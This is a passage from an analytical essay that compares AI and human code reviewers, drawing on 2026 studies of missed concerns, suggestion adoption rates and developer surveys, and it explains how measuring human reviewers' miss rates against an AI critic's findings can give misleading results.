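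Two people checked each AI review and counted a concern as covered only if they could quote a passage that raised the same concern. The concerns the AI reviewers missed were not mostly trivial. Where the outcome was known, the programmers who had proposed the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed and on 55% of those that at least one raised. Both percentages are partly a result of the method, because the researchers had used such action as one sign that a concern was valid. Since this applies to both, the AI reviewers still do not seem to have picked out the most important concerns.

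About a third of the human reviewers' concerns were that something was missing, such as a rule or command the agent would need. Others questioned whether the text had any value. For instance, a reviewer of the video-calling program Jitsi Meet objected that an instruction file only listed the program's dependencies. The AI reviewers raised one of the 146 concerns of this kind. They had access to the whole codebase, but judging such a concern also requires knowing what the project's developers want.

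Cursory reviews may also explain some of the misses. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters, and many of these dismissed the change in a sentence. The other two reviewers wrote more but still covered less than 4% of the concerns. The study didn't test how many of the AI reviewers' valid findings human reviewers had missed, so it doesn't show that they were thorough.

AI reviewers recover more of people's comments on code, though still a minority. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human review comments into automatic tests that a program passes only if the problem is fixed. A coding agent then tries to fix the program using an AI reviewer's comments. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, individual AI reviewers scored 20% to 32% on this benchmark, and four together scored 41.5%.

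Results at Meta were lower. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, tested two AI reviewers on 208 AI-written changes in which people had identified a real problem. Meta's existing AI reviewer found 3.3% of the known issues, and a new system found 9.7%. The test excluded issues that a reviewer couldn't identify from the changed code, so missing context can't easily explain these figures. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than the best one in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

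### Which comments developers act on

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. In many of them, the reviewer suggested replacement code that the developer could adopt directly. Developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers far more often than those from AI reviewers.

| | People | AI agents |
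|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Approximate number adopted | 330 | 5,500 |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the totals and shares. AI agents made so many suggestions that developers adopted about as many from them as from people, and many more that concerned defects. But the table leaves out defects that people described only in words, and people proposed replacement code in only about a fifth of their conversations. Human suggestions seem to have been more precise, since developers adopted a larger share of them, though the agents still seem to have found thousands of problems worth fixing.

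Developers can also reject a suggestion without doubting that the problem is real. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% of these cases the suggested code was wrong, but in 24.0% the developer had applied a different fix. These cases may not be typical, because more than 85% of reviews started by AI agents ended without a reply. Adoption also depends on who or what made the suggestion, because a programmer may need a human reviewer's approval before the project accepts her code but can often ignore an automated comment.

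Maddila and colleagues compared the topics of human and AI code review comments at Meta. Security accounted for 19.1% of human comments and 2.0% of AI comments, while correctness accounted for 44.4% of human comments and 25.5% of AI comments. AI comments were more often about best practices (30.8%, compared with 7.2% of human comments).

The comparison included only human comments that had led to a code change, but its AI comments included many that engineers had ignored. Among the 712 AI comments that engineers had acted on, 46.1% were about correctness and 20.1% about security, almost the same as for people. An unfiltered sample of human comments might also have contained more remarks about best practices. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the AI reviewer made many comments of little value, but it is weak evidence that the AI reviewer found fewer security flaws than people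 did. If the AI reviewer wrote ten times as many comments as people, the 2.0% of its comments about security would be about as many as the 19.1% of theirs.

### Few reviewers now work unaided

Deployed code review is becoming a poor place to measure what people miss on their own, because most reviewers already use AI. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of these, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and only 1% had no experience of AI review.

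AI use also changes what people look for. In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a program's design and purpose. Some interviewees said AI could clear up low-level problems first. If reviewers leave those bugs to a critic, their own catch rate will fall, even if they could still find the bugs when working alone. Reviewers were also under more pressure. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 19% said less often.

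AI may have partly or wholly written some of the comments that people post. Among respondents who answered questions about how they used AI for reviewing, 39% had edited AI-generated comments before posting them, and 13% had posted unchanged ones by hand. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify AI-assisted comments from human accounts, so some of their "human" suggestions may have come from a model.

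In the survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse, but Newman and colleagues did not test whether the reviews had improved or whether AI helped reviewers find more bugs. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because a heavy workload had led them to adopt it.

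### How critics and people can both miss most of what the other finds

A critic can catch 64% of the bugs people let through and still miss more than 95% of the concerns people raise, because these are different kinds of problems. The bugs come from CRBugBench, which contains confirmed bugs and excludes complaints about style, naming and documentation. The concerns are about instruction files and are largely judgments about what a text should say and whether anyone needs it.

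*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 739 comments from human reviewers on 240 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had reported. About 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful issues.

These figures imply that ChatGPT found roughly 70 of the issues people had raised and about 680 meaningful ones they had not. Each side therefore missed about 90% of the issues the other raised, counting only ChatGPT's meaningful ones. Many of these issues were probably suggestions for improvement rather than bugs, so neither percentage is a miss rate for flaws. Someone who saw only one of the percentages could easily conclude that the side that missed those issues was the worse reviewer.

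This affects measurements of the human detection gap. In a new hypothetical batch of 40 flaws, for example, 30 are visible in the code, and only someone who knows what the project needs can recognise the other 10.

| | Flaws | Reviewer found | Critic found | Both found | Reviewer's true miss rate | Miss rate on the critic's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible in the code** | 30 | 6 | 25 | 5 | 80% | 80% |
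| **Needs project knowledge** | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0% |
| **All** | 40 | 12 | 26 | 6 | 70% | 77% |

The critic's list gives the right miss rate for flaws visible in the code. It gives almost no information about flaws that aren't visible in the code, because it contains only one of them. The combined miss rate of 77% is too high because 25 of the critic's 26 findings are of the kind the reviewer is worse at catching. Researchers should therefore report a separate miss rate for each kind of flaw, and none for kinds the critic rarely finds.

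This problem is probably smaller for OpenAI's 2024 experiment than for deployed review, because the question and answer contained most of the information a critic needed. In ordinary rating work, an answer can also fail because it leaves something out or is based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. If a critic seldom detects such failures, its results can't show how many of them raters miss.
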